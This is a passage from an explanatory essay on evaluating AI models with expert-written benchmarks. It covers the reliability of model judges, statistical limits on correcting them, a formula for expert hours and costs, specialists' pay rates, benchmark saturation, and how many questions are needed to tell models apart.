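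The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80 with the three most confident experts and 0.61 with all eight. The November version had a correlation of 0.63 with the three and 0.75 with all eight. The better judge therefore depends on which experts are used as the standard. The three confident experts came from the same institution and may have shared habits as well as knowledge.

With so few recipes, chance could explain much of the difference. A correlation of 0.61 from a sample of 20 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. But the experts also disagreed with each other. The three had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, on whether a laboratory could carry out a recipe. For all eight the figure was −0.58, which means no agreement at all, so there was no consensus for a judge to match. A rubric would hide this disagreement, because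 its writer would have settled the question alone.

These judges were still far better than older automatic measures of text similarity, which had correlations close to zero or negative. The judges are two years old, and newer models may do better, but someone would still have to choose which experts to follow.

### Taking the median of several graders

A model judge can also give the same submission different grades on different runs. Lee and colleagues had two judges each mark the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was nevertheless more consistent on individual criteria. A submission had to meet every criterion in a group to pass, so one changed mark could change the grade. The team dealt with this by running GPT-6 Astra four times and requiring at least three passes on each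 criterion.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asks models to write step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the answers are graded. Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and an answer reaches a level only if it meets all the requirements up to that point. A score of 5 or more means that the procedure is feasible. A model grades each answer ten times, and the institute reports the median. It can also use models from different companies as graders, so that the biases of a single model family don't decide the result.

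Suppose a model judge grades the same answer ten times. Nine runs give it 6 points, and one run misreads it and gives 1. The mean is 5.5, but the median is still 6. If the correct score is 4 and most of the runs overlook the same missing step, the median will be wrong too.

Something similar happened with a task on genetically engineering petunias. The rubric required an answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Many answers mentioned only a generic vector, and the grader tended to accept this. Human experts, who followed the rubric closely, checked a sample of the answers the grader had called feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of those they checked. The sample was small because the institute's procedure is to check five such answers per task. It also included no answers that the grader had rejected, so it can't show whether the grader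 was sometimes too strict.

The institute could fix the rubric by stating that a generic vector is wrong. But Pencharz and colleagues found that little of this tuning carries over to a task in another field. Such problems also tend to appear only when newer models write more detailed answers. And if an answer uses a valid method that the experts didn't list, the grader gives it a low score. Specialists therefore have to revisit the rubric from time to time, even if they don't grade the answers themselves.

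### How many expert marks a judge can save

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most projects either treat a model judge's marks as correct or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. A more reliable method is to have experts mark a random sample of answers and use their marks to correct the judge's.

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 70%. Experts mark 200 of the same answers. On those 200, the judge passes 71% and the experts pass 64%. The judge's pass rate seems to be seven points too high, so the corrected score is 63%. This method has no built-in bias, however poor the judge is, because the experts measure the judge's error. But measuring it on only 200 answers limits how precise the result can be.

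Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such a correction can save. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's pass marks and the experts'. They prove that the judge can multiply the value of each expert mark by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

no matter how many extra answers it marks. This holds for every unbiased method that uses a random sample and relies only on the pass marks. They then consider a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case *ρ*² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. The correction can save no more than half of the expert marks.

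Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge marks 90 of the 100 as an expert would. The most useful judge with that level of agreement would reject all ten wrong answers and, by mistake, ten correct ones. The 80 answers it passes are all correct and need no further checking, but each of the 20 it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong.

The remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the judge. The ratio is 1.8, so 100 expert marks with the judge are as informative as 180 without it. The gain is small because the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. If it missed five wrong answers and rejected five correct ones, the ratio would fall to about 1.25.

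When the model and the judge are equally accurate, the best possible factor is twice their accuracy.

| Accuracy of model and judge | Best factor | Expert marks needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 714 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 625 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 556 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 505 |

Dorner and colleagues also estimated the factor from real data. On MMLU, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

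They also show that a judge with high agreement can get a ranking badly wrong. They used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of which were right, as the answer key for a series of imaginary models, each a copy of Claude with more of its mistakes corrected than the last. This heavily distorted the ranking, because a model that corrects a mistake it shares with GPT-4 loses a mark. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the models in almost the right order.

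### When the limit does not apply

The limit of 2 assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A rubric is meant to make judging easier, since the judge only has to recognise the science, not know it already. If a model is right 70% of the time and the judge agrees with experts on 99% of its answers, one expert mark used alongside the judge's marks could be worth more than 20 expert marks used alone.

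The judges in *ProfBench* fall well short of this. GPT-5, the best model there, scored 65.9%, so the judges probably agreed with the experts more often than the model met the criteria, and the limit of 2 doesn't apply. The general formula still applies. If the judge and the experts give "yes" marks equally often, the correlation equals kappa, and a kappa of 0.58 gives a factor of only about 1.5. For the same judge, the factor is about 2.3 in physics and 1.2 in chemistry. These rough estimates suggest that even with detailed rubrics, a correction would need most of the expert marks in chemistry.

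If a team doesn't correct the judge, grading each new model takes no expert time, but the score may contain an unmeasured bias. The close totals in *ProfBench* are some reassurance, though they cover only three models from 2025. A judge's bias can differ between models, so a check on old models doesn't guarantee a fair score for a new one.

The savings are smaller still in a narrow field, because the limit of 2 assumes that the judge marks far more answers than the experts do. In the superconductivity study, each system produced only 67 answers. If specialists marked 34 of them as pass or fail and a judge marked all 67, the 34 expert marks would be worth only about 45 marks without a judge, even with *ρ*² at 0.5.

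## What a question set costs in expert hours and money

Grading is only part of the expert time that a question set takes. If the team tests only a few models, writing and reviewing the questions usually take far longer. A short formula adds up both parts:

hours = (*N* / *y*)(*w* + *k r*) + *M N q g*

### The formula and a worked example

The first half of the formula is the time to build the set, and the second half is the time to grade the models' answers. The values in the last column are assumptions for a worked example.

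| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Questions in the finished set | 200 |
| *y* | Yield, the share of drafts that survive filtering and review | 0.5 |
| *w* | Hours to write one draft, with its key or rubric and worked solution | 4 |
| *k* | Reviewers per draft | 2 |
| *r* | Hours per review | 1 |
| *M* | Models tested | 6 |
| *q* | Graders per answer | 2 |
| *g* | Hours to grade one answer | 1/6 (10 minutes) |

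If half the drafts are kept, experts must write 400 to get 200 questions. Each draft takes four hours to write and two to review, so building the set takes 2,400 hours. The six models produce 1,200 answers, and two graders spend ten minutes each on every answer, which adds 400 hours. The total is 2,800 hours, or $280,000 at $100 an hour. Each additional model adds about 67 hours of grading, or $6,700.

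Each finished question takes 12 hours to build, because each draft takes six hours to write and review and only half the drafts are kept.

The formula assumes that reviewers see every draft. If a difficulty filter removed all the discarded drafts in the example before review, reviewers would see only 200 drafts and the team would save 400 hours.

### Which terms matter most

The next table halves and doubles one term at a time, starting from the total of 2,800 hours.

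| Term changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (*N*) | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Yield (*y*) | 5,200 | 1,600 |
| Writing time (*w*) | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| Reviewers or review time (*k* or *r*) | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Models, graders or grading time (*M*, *q* or *g*) | 2,600 | 3,200 |

The number of questions and the yield affect the cost most. A team can choose the number of questions, but the yield depends partly on current models and falls as they improve.

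Some terms could easily change by more than a factor of two. An hour is enough for a reviewer to read a worked solution, but often not to solve the problem independently. Wang and colleagues wanted the research problems in FrontierScience to take at least three to five hours. If both reviewers in the example spent four hours solving each draft, the total would rise to 5,200 hours, the same as if the yield had halved.

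Grading takes a larger share of expert time as the team tests more models. In the example, it takes as long as building the question set after 36 models. Ten minutes is also short for grading an open-ended answer. Materials scientists needed 23 minutes to grade one recipe, and at that rate grading would take as long as building by the sixteenth model. If a program marks the answers, testing more models takes no expert time.

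### Hours that projects have reported

Reported writing times vary widely. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 physics problems, each comparable to a warm-up exercise that a professor might give a junior graduate student. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average.

Most of that time went into steps that a simpler project would shorten. Writers had to supply solutions, often more detailed than a journal paper. They usually revised each problem with the coordinators at least three times, and the most complex ones up to ten times. Researchers from closely related areas then reviewed the problem, and other physicists checked the derivation.

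The 71 problems therefore took more than 2,840 hours, slightly more than the whole worked example took, for about a third as many questions. The team also divided the problems into 190 smaller questions, which works out at about 15 hours each. This work produced answers that software can grade, so anyone can submit a new model's answers to Zhu and colleagues' server without asking a physicist to read them.

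*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a figure similar to the one for physics, over 40 hours per task, for FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks written by people who maintain software projects.

Each of the 80 tasks in *ProfBench* took its writer 10 to 20 hours, which comes to 800 to 1,600 hours in all, not counting reviewers' time. Wang and colleagues limited each writer to five tasks to keep the tasks varied. With this limit, a project has to find more specialists for the same total hours.

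*Sci-Rho* (2026) took relatively little work to make. Eight people wrote its 606 question templates in five weeks. Each template is a small program that produces many versions of a science or mathematics problem with a picture. Even if all eight worked full time, they spent an average of less than three hours on each template, including checking one another's work. They were science graduates, advanced undergraduates or olympiad medallists, and they could adapt existing problems. Questions about the current state of a research field need writers with more specialised knowledge and can't be adapted from existing problems.

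### Payments per question

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, advertised for up to three people to write problems for a new mathematics benchmark. The advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. It doesn't name the benchmark, but the description fits FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs.

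Epoch AI expected each full-time writer to contribute 30 to 100 questions over four to six months. Dividing the monthly payments among those questions adds $80 to $400 to each, which brings the total to roughly $380 to $1,400 per question. This total includes some review, because the writers also had to check one another's work. The $1,200 in the worked example falls within this range.

The advert also puts average earnings at about $10,000 a month, which allows an estimate of the hours per question. About $8,000 of that would come from questions, which is the pay for eight of the hardest or 27 of the easiest. A writer working 160 hours a month would therefore spend between 6 and 20 hours on each question and earn about $62 an hour.

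Epoch AI offered much more for problems that would challenge even professional mathematicians. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve. In spring 2025, 30 mathematicians met for a weekend to finish the set and found 10 such problems. Most attempts earned nothing, and each successful problem took an average of six person-days, not counting preparation.

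A reward for defeating a model also pays for wrong answer keys, so reviewers need to check each answer before the money changes hands.

Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes instead of a fee. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes a pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. This averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, a sixth of the building cost in the worked example.

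The low figure is misleading, because the prizes paid for only a small part of the work. At least 1,950 of the public questions won nothing. About 13,000 submissions reached the reviewers, so the average submission earned $38. Even if each took only an hour to write, the writers spent 13,000 hours, which would have cost $1.3 million at $100 an hour. Each submission also received one to three first-round reviews, which add 2,200 to 6,500 hours if each review took ten minutes. The prize pool did not cover the reviewers' or organisers' time.

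| Question set | Expert hours per question | Cost at $100 an hour | Amount offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, building only | 12 (assumed) | $1,200 | |
| *Sci-Rho* | Under 3 | Under $300 | Above the local minimum wage |
| *ProfBench* | 10–20, plus review | $1,000–2,000, plus review | Well above the minimum wage |
| CritPt | Over 40 | Over $4,000 | |
| Epoch AI's contractors | 6–20 (estimated) | $600–2,000 | $380–1,400 |
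| FrontierMath's hardest problems | | | $7,500 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | | | $200 on average, in prizes |

### What an hour costs

The $100 an hour in the example is a realistic rate for a scientist with a PhD. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project for OpenAI on which at least 300 people earned that much for answering PhD-level questions. One question was to compare methods for studying DNA sequences that regulate genes. An answer took about two hours on average, so it cost about $200.

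Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires specialists by the hour to help train and test AI models. It gives its average rate as $90 an hour, and Staton put it at $95 in a profile for the Financial Times. Its adverts for scientists tend to offer less. Mercor has advertised $60 to $70 an hour for people with a PhD in biology, $72 to $80 for writing and reviewing mathematics problems, and $80 to $90 for a *Geophysics Expert* to design and review tests based on mineral-exploration data.

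Other professions earn far more. Staton found that radiologists earn up to $375 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 for lawyers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports $1,000 for some gig workers. The worked example's 2,800 hours would cost $182,000 at a biologist's rate of $65 an hour and $1.12 million at a lawyer's rate of $400.

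A client that hires through an agency also pays more than the specialist receives. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, report that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion and that it was paying contractors over $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. If the two figures cover the same period, clients pay roughly $137 for every $100 contractors receive.

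Some projects pay only for accepted questions, so writers earn nothing for rejected drafts. Mercor's *IMO Experts*, an advert for people with experience of mathematics competitions, makes payment depend on the client accepting each problem or review. If a draft takes four hours and the fee is $400, a writer earns $100 an hour when every draft is accepted, $50 when half are, and $25 when a quarter are. The organisers pay the same amount per accepted question in all three cases, but writers may leave if too many of their drafts fail.

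### Authorship and goodwill

Projects without much money often reward contributors with authorship. Humanity's Last Exam offered authorship as well as the prizes, and the paper later appeared in *Nature*. The *CritPt* paper has more than 60 authors, and the team also gave contributors access to leading models. In the superconductivity study, the specialists who wrote the questions and graded the answers are among the 23 authors.

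Rewarding specialists with authorship costs the organisers nothing, but whoever pays the specialists' salaries still pays for their time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge support from a private foundation, a university fellowship and US government agencies. Their main text doesn't give the panel's hours or pay, so another group couldn't use it to draw up a budget.

Liu and colleagues say that the experts who worked on LifeSciBench were paid, but not how much or for how many hours. They leave out the experts' names at the request of the company that recruited them. *ProfBench* reports that its writers' hourly pay was often higher than that of full-time jobs in their professions, but gives no figure.

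Mathematicians at the FrontierMath weekend also got to spend two days with colleagues from their research area. Epoch AI covered their travel and expected each to bring a problem prepared in advance.

People who contribute partly out of goodwill may care who benefits. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors didn't know this and that it should have told them more systematically. A mathematician might accept a modest fee from a non-profit but ask for more, or refuse, if the work is for an AI company.

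### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only writing, reviewing and grading, but someone also has to recruit the experts, chase late drafts and settle disputes. Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* advertised a seven-month post at $200,000 a year to lead the creation of about 1,000 problems. The salary for seven months comes to about $117,000, or $117 per problem, excluding payments to the writers.

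Some sets also need custom software. For a collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI has to write a separate program to check solutions to each problem. It says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because both the problems and the programs take a lot of work. It sells access to the programs to help pay for more problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

Repairs can take more expert time than grading. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the 200 questions in the worked example needed repair, and each repair took as long as a new draft with two reviews, the experts would need another 504 hours, more than they spent grading all six models.

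Organisers may also pay people to take the test, to find out how well humans do on it. Epoch AI paid participants in its *FrontierMath competition* $150 each for four and a half hours of problem-solving, or about $33 an hour. It also gave $10,000 in prizes to the best performers. The hourly rate is low, but a set that covers many specialties needs a separate group of people for each one.

Computing is usually a small part of the cost. A full run of *ProfBench* with OpenAI's o3 model cost $48. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $300 for HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, and $8,000 for PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce machine-learning research. Of the three, only PaperBench costs more than the $6,700 for expert grading of one model in the worked example.

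### The price of an hour and the scarcity of the person

Guo and colleagues call their grading "highly laborious and expensive", but the cost was probably modest by the standards of the AI industry. If each of the 402 answers took 23 minutes, grading them all once would take 154 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the nine graders. That would cost $15,400 at $100 an hour. Even at the lawyers' rate of $400, it would cost less than $62,000, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in total every hour.

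The bigger obstacle was that the few people who could do the work already had jobs. Hourly rates are a poor measure of this scarcity because they depend heavily on what people can earn elsewhere. A lawyer with a common specialty can cost several times as much as a physicist whose knowledge only a few dozen people share. Mercor, advertising for biologists at $60 to $70 an hour, noted that it had recently hired 100. But a biology PhD is a broad qualification, and 100 people who hold one might not include a single specialist in the topic of a particular question.

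Because experts are busy, large projects hire many of them for a few hours each. Brazeal and Shimozawa's figures imply that the average Mercor contractor earns about $470 a week, or roughly five hours' work at $95 an hour. If the 12 specialists on the superconductivity panel each worked five hours a week, they would need 47 weeks to complete the 2,800 hours in the worked example, but nearly 12 years if they could spare only 20 hours a year each.

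A higher fee might persuade some experts to give up other work, but it can't quickly produce more people with decades of experience in the field. It would probably attract physicists from neighbouring fields instead, and their answer keys would be more likely to be outdated.

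## Why expert-written tests do not scale

The number of questions a test needs depends on how precise its scores have to be. If a few dozen questions were enough to measure a model, a small panel of specialists could test every new model.

### How precise a small test is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unlimited supply. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

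√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. The table shows the margin for a model that gets half its answers right, and what each set would take to build at the 12 hours per question of the worked example. (The projects' real hours were different.)

| Questions | A set of this size | 95% margin | Hours to build at 12 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | FrontierScience's public research problems in one subject | ±22 points | 240 |
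| 67 | The superconductivity study | ±12 points | 804 |
| 750 | LifeSciBench | ±3.6 points | 9,000 |
| 2,500 | Humanity's Last Exam | ±2 points | 30,000 |

A score of 50% on 67 questions is therefore compatible with a true score anywhere from 38% to 62%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A panel would need 268 questions for a margin of six points instead of 12, and more than 1,000 for three points. The margin is smaller when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. At 90% correct, 67 questions give a margin of about seven points.

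The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Some reading tests include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one such test. Expert-written sets can have the same problem, because a specialist may write several questions about one topic. If the 67 questions came in pairs that a model always got both right or both wrong, the margin would be 17 points instead of 12.

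Running the same model several times and averaging the results helps a little, because it reduces the chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs then reduce the variance by a third, four runs by half, and no number of runs by more than two-thirds. With that spread, the margin of error for 67 questions would never fall below seven points. Extra runs take little work if software marks the answers, but in the superconductivity study the specialists would have had to grade another 67 answers per system for each run.

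### How many questions it takes to compare two models

Many users only want to know which of two models is better. Miller's method for planning such a comparison comes down to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*².

Here *d* is the gap to detect and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size *d*.

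Suppose two models score close to 50%, and the true gap between them is five points. If each answers its own set of questions, *v* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and each model needs about 1,570 questions.

If both models answer the same questions, the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions and the gap between the models is five points. The better model alone is then right on 12.5% and the other alone on 7.5%, so *v* is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 questions are enough.

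| Gap to detect | Separate sets, questions per model | Same questions for both | Hours to build the shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 150 | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 | 7,440 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 1,740 | 20,880 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 3,920 | 47,040 |

Miller gets a lower figure, 969 questions, for a three-point gap by assuming that a model's score on a question doesn't vary from run to run. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Humanity's Last Exam has that many, but LifeSciBench, FrontierScience, ProfBench and CritPt have fewer.

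With 67 shared questions, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 14 points. The formula is for right-or-wrong marks, so it fits the superconductivity study's three-point grades only roughly, but it helps explain the study's results. NotebookLM's lead over the other systems was large enough for a small test to detect. The study found no significant difference in comprehensiveness between the custom system and the web systems, but with so few questions, this is only weak evidence that they were equally good.

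A precise result in one field is also weak evidence about performance in another. Organisers would need 12,400 questions and 148,800 hours of work to detect a five-point gap in each of 20 specialties, which would cost about $15 million at $100 an hour.

### How quickly models catch up

Even a large set is useful only while models still get many of its questions wrong. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by people with PhDs, appeared in November 2023. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% on it, compared with 70% for experts. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

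Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, removed GPQA Diamond from the index in September 2026, 34 months after GPQA's release, because the test was saturated. A set that costs $240,000 to build, as in the worked example, costs about $7,000 per month of use if it lasts 34 months, and $20,000 per month if models saturate it in a year.

Humanity's Last Exam was supposed to be much harder, and GPT-5 scored only 25% on it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the refined set may have easier questions or fewer errors in its answer key. HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models,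 so it isn't saturated yet.

Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Questions that depend on obscure facts may therefore stay difficult for models longer than questions that can be worked out, which would favour tests of a specialised literature.

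Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 tests as "legacy", compared with nine in the current index. The 14 include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the original CritPt and SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research. The company dropped some of them for reasons other than being too easy. It replaced CritPt, for example, with a second version revised by the test's authors.

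A test can also stay useful if someone keeps updating it. For the latest version of its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and those it had made public, added new ones, and revised any that were ambiguous or wrong. That is a lot of work for a test with 3,000 questions, and a volunteer panel of physicists is unlikely to do the same every year.

Saturation is a problem only for some purposes. A score of 98% helps a laboratory judge whether it can trust a model with routine questions in its field, but does not show which of the five best models is the strongest.

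### Results that are old when they appear

If specialists grade the answers, the scores can go out of date before the questions do. In the superconductivity study, the systems answered in December 2024, specialists graded the answers in early 2025, and the paper appeared in November 2025.

The leading models change much faster than that. Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis's index on 4 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 led it on 27 October. The company changed several of the index's tests between those dates, which may explain part of the change in ranking. Even so, the 2025 scores would have been little help to a reader choosing a system for cuprate research.

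Guo and colleagues expect their questions and rubric to remain valuable for testing other systems. This is reasonable because the literature on cuprates changes more slowly than the models do, but scoring another system still requires grading its answers.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Nine people could do the estimated 154 hours of grading in a few weeks if they had the time. A team could also publish its grades as they came in and write the paper later. This would shorten the delay for the first group of systems, but results for each later group would still depend on when the specialists could grade them.

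### Fewer drafts defeat better models

Replacing questions that models have learned to answer gets more expensive as models improve. If organisers keep only drafts that current models answer incorrectly, the yield *y* (the share of drafts accepted) falls, and the expert hours per accepted question rise in proportion to 1/*y*.

In the worked example, a draft takes four hours to write and two to review. Suppose a draft is rejected only if it fails the difficulty filter. The table shows the hours needed per accepted question if reviewers see every draft and if they see only those that pass the filter.

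| Drafts that models solve | Yield | Hours if reviewers see every draft | Hours if the filter comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12 | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 30 | 22 |
| 90% | 10% | 60 | 42 |
| 95% | 5% | 120 | 82 |
| 98% | 2% | 300 | 202 |

Discarding the drafts that models can solve before experts review them saves review time, but writing still takes most of the hours. When models go from solving 90% of the drafts to solving 95%, half as many drafts survive, so the hours per surviving question almost double. A larger share of the surviving questions also has wrong answer keys, so reviewers should spend longer on each one.

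No project has published its yield year by year with the same writers and rules, but CritPt gives some idea of the trend. Its second version has 70 research-level physics problems. According to Artificial Analysis, at its release seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. The company's index uses only the other 40.

The original CritPt problems took experts more than 40 hours each. If the 70 problems in the second version took as long, the experts spent about 70 hours for each of the 40 that remain, because the other 30 no longer help to separate the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solves the 30 easier ones, it solves about 59 of the 70, and a stricter rule that excluded every problem it can solve would leave only 11, or about 250 hours of work for each.

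Other question sets would also lose most of their questions if they were filtered with newer models. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that models from 2024 got wrong. Filtering the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond again, using only Claude Opus 5.5, would remove 680. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, so filtering with it would have left one.

These figures probably exaggerate the fall in yield, because the experts wrote the questions before the newest models existed. Writers who can test their drafts on a current model learn what kinds of question it gets wrong and write more of those. But harder questions usually take longer to write, so the extra cost may come from more hours per draft instead of more rejected drafts.

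Organisers can avoid falling yield by not filtering questions, as with LifeSciBench, but a growing share of the questions will then fail to separate the leading models. Falling yield is therefore mainly a problem for tests meant to rank the strongest models.

### When a field has only a few dozen specialists

In a field as small as cuprate superconductivity, organisers can't buy as many expert hours as they need, although the calculations so far assume they can.

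Suppose 40 people know a field well enough to write and check such questions, and each can spare 20 hours a year. Together they have 800 hours a year, enough for about 67 questions at 12 hours each. Writing the 620 questions needed to detect a five-point gap would take them more than nine years.

By then, models would be able to answer many of the early questions. If each question stays useful for 34 months, as long as GPQA lasted in the index, the field would have at most about 190 useful questions at a time. With 190 shared questions, the smallest score gap it could reliably detect is about nine points. Time spent grading would reduce the number of questions further.

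If a higher fee persuaded each specialist to give 40 hours a year instead of 20, the 620 questions would take less than five years. But a professor with students, a laboratory and a teaching load can't give up most of the week for any ordinary fee. An organiser could pay a university to release someone from teaching for a term, which would provide hundreds of hours but also take that person away from the research that keeps their knowledge current.

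Small panels also struggle because one person can't do every job on the same question. If a question needs a writer, two reviewers and two graders, all different people, it takes up almost half of a panel of 12. Having writers grade answers to their own questions reduces the number of people needed, but it makes the test depend more on each writer's view of a disputed subject.

As models improve, fewer people may also be able to write questions that are hard enough. The experts who took GPQA scored 22 points lower than GPT-5.2 did two years later. Having a PhD in the subject no longer makes it very likely that a person can write questions the best models get wrong, although people can write questions they couldn't answer in an exam, because they have more time and can start from a result they already know.

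None of this applies to broad subjects. OpenAI found hundreds of specialists for LifeSciBench, and in subjects that large the limit is how much the organisers are willing to spend. At $100 an hour, building a set of 620 questions in each of 100 fields would cost $74 million, about a tenth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a year. An AI company could afford that, but it could not find enough qualified people in the narrowest fields.

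### When a ranking is enough

The case for large tests is weaker if users need to know only how models rank, not their exact scores. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the accuracy of image-recognition models often changes from one set of images to another, even between similar sets, while their ranking stays surprisingly stable.

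Hardt gives the example of ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers made as different as possible from ImageNet, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam also left the models in nearly the same order, though they raised the scores.

Small tests can also rank models better than their margins of error suggest. Suppose again that exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the questions. On a test of 67 questions, the better model will come out ahead about 97% of the time if the true gap is 10 points, 82% if it is five, and 64% if it is two (counting a tie as half). So even with a 12-point margin of error on each score, the test can usually identify the better model when the gap is large, but it is not much better than tossing a coin when the gap is small.

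Hardt argues that rankings of language models are less dependable than rankings of image-recognition models, partly because nobody controls what language models train on. A weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Training every model on the same practice material before the test can correct this, but in a narrow field specialists would have to write that material too. Outsiders also can't always retrain a commercial model.

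The other is that many benchmarks now combine scores from different kinds of tasks. Hardt compares this to an election, where the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. Adding weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones. Artificial Analysis's index shows how much the choice of tasks matters. When the company moved from version 4.3 to version 5, the gap between the leading model and the best one in the open-weights category grew from 3 points to 12. (Open-weights models are those whose developers let others download them.)

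In version 5, six models each lead at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest overall score, but GPT-6 Astra scores 11 points higher on the hard CritPt problems. That lead is uncertain, even after five runs of each model, because there are only 40 problems. The open-weights model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads a test of command-line work, although its overall score is 12 points below the highest. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to the best model for one specialty, and identifying that model still requires a specialist test.

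Hardt's argument works best for a single kind of task, with models that differ clearly and have had similar preparation. It doesn't help a physicist who has already chosen a model and wants to know how often its answers are wrong, because even the best of six systems may be unreliable.

### More questions or more checking

If expert time is limited, organisers have to decide whether to spend it on more questions or on checking each one more carefully. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied a simple version of this choice, in which organisers want to find the better of two models using yes-or-no questions. They can pay for a fixed number of expert answers, which may be wrong. They can get one answer for each question, or several for fewer questions and use the majority answer as the key.

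The paper proves that one answer per question is best if the budget is large enough. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of values found the same result for smaller budgets.

Suppose experts are right 80% of the time and the organisers can pay for 600 expert answers. As before, exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions, and the true gap between the models is five points.

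- **600 questions with one expert answer each.** Wrong keys shrink the expected gap from five points to three. The better model comes out ahead about 95% of the time.
- **200 questions with three expert answers each.** The majority is right 89.6% of the time, so the expected gap is four points. But with a third as many questions, random variation is 1.7 times as large, and the better model comes out ahead only about 90% of the time.

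Dorner and Hardt's advice makes sense for photographs, which are almost free to collect. But they make an exception for questions that are costly to produce, as expert-written ones are. They make another for cases where organisers need a model's exact accuracy, because errors in the answer key don't average out as the set grows. If the key is 80% accurate, a perfect model would score 80% on 600 questions or on 6,000.

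How expensive a question has to be before extra checks pay off follows from the same calculation. Let *q* be the chance that one expert is right, and let *c* be the cost of writing a question divided by the cost of one expert answer. For ranking two models, three answers per question are better than one when

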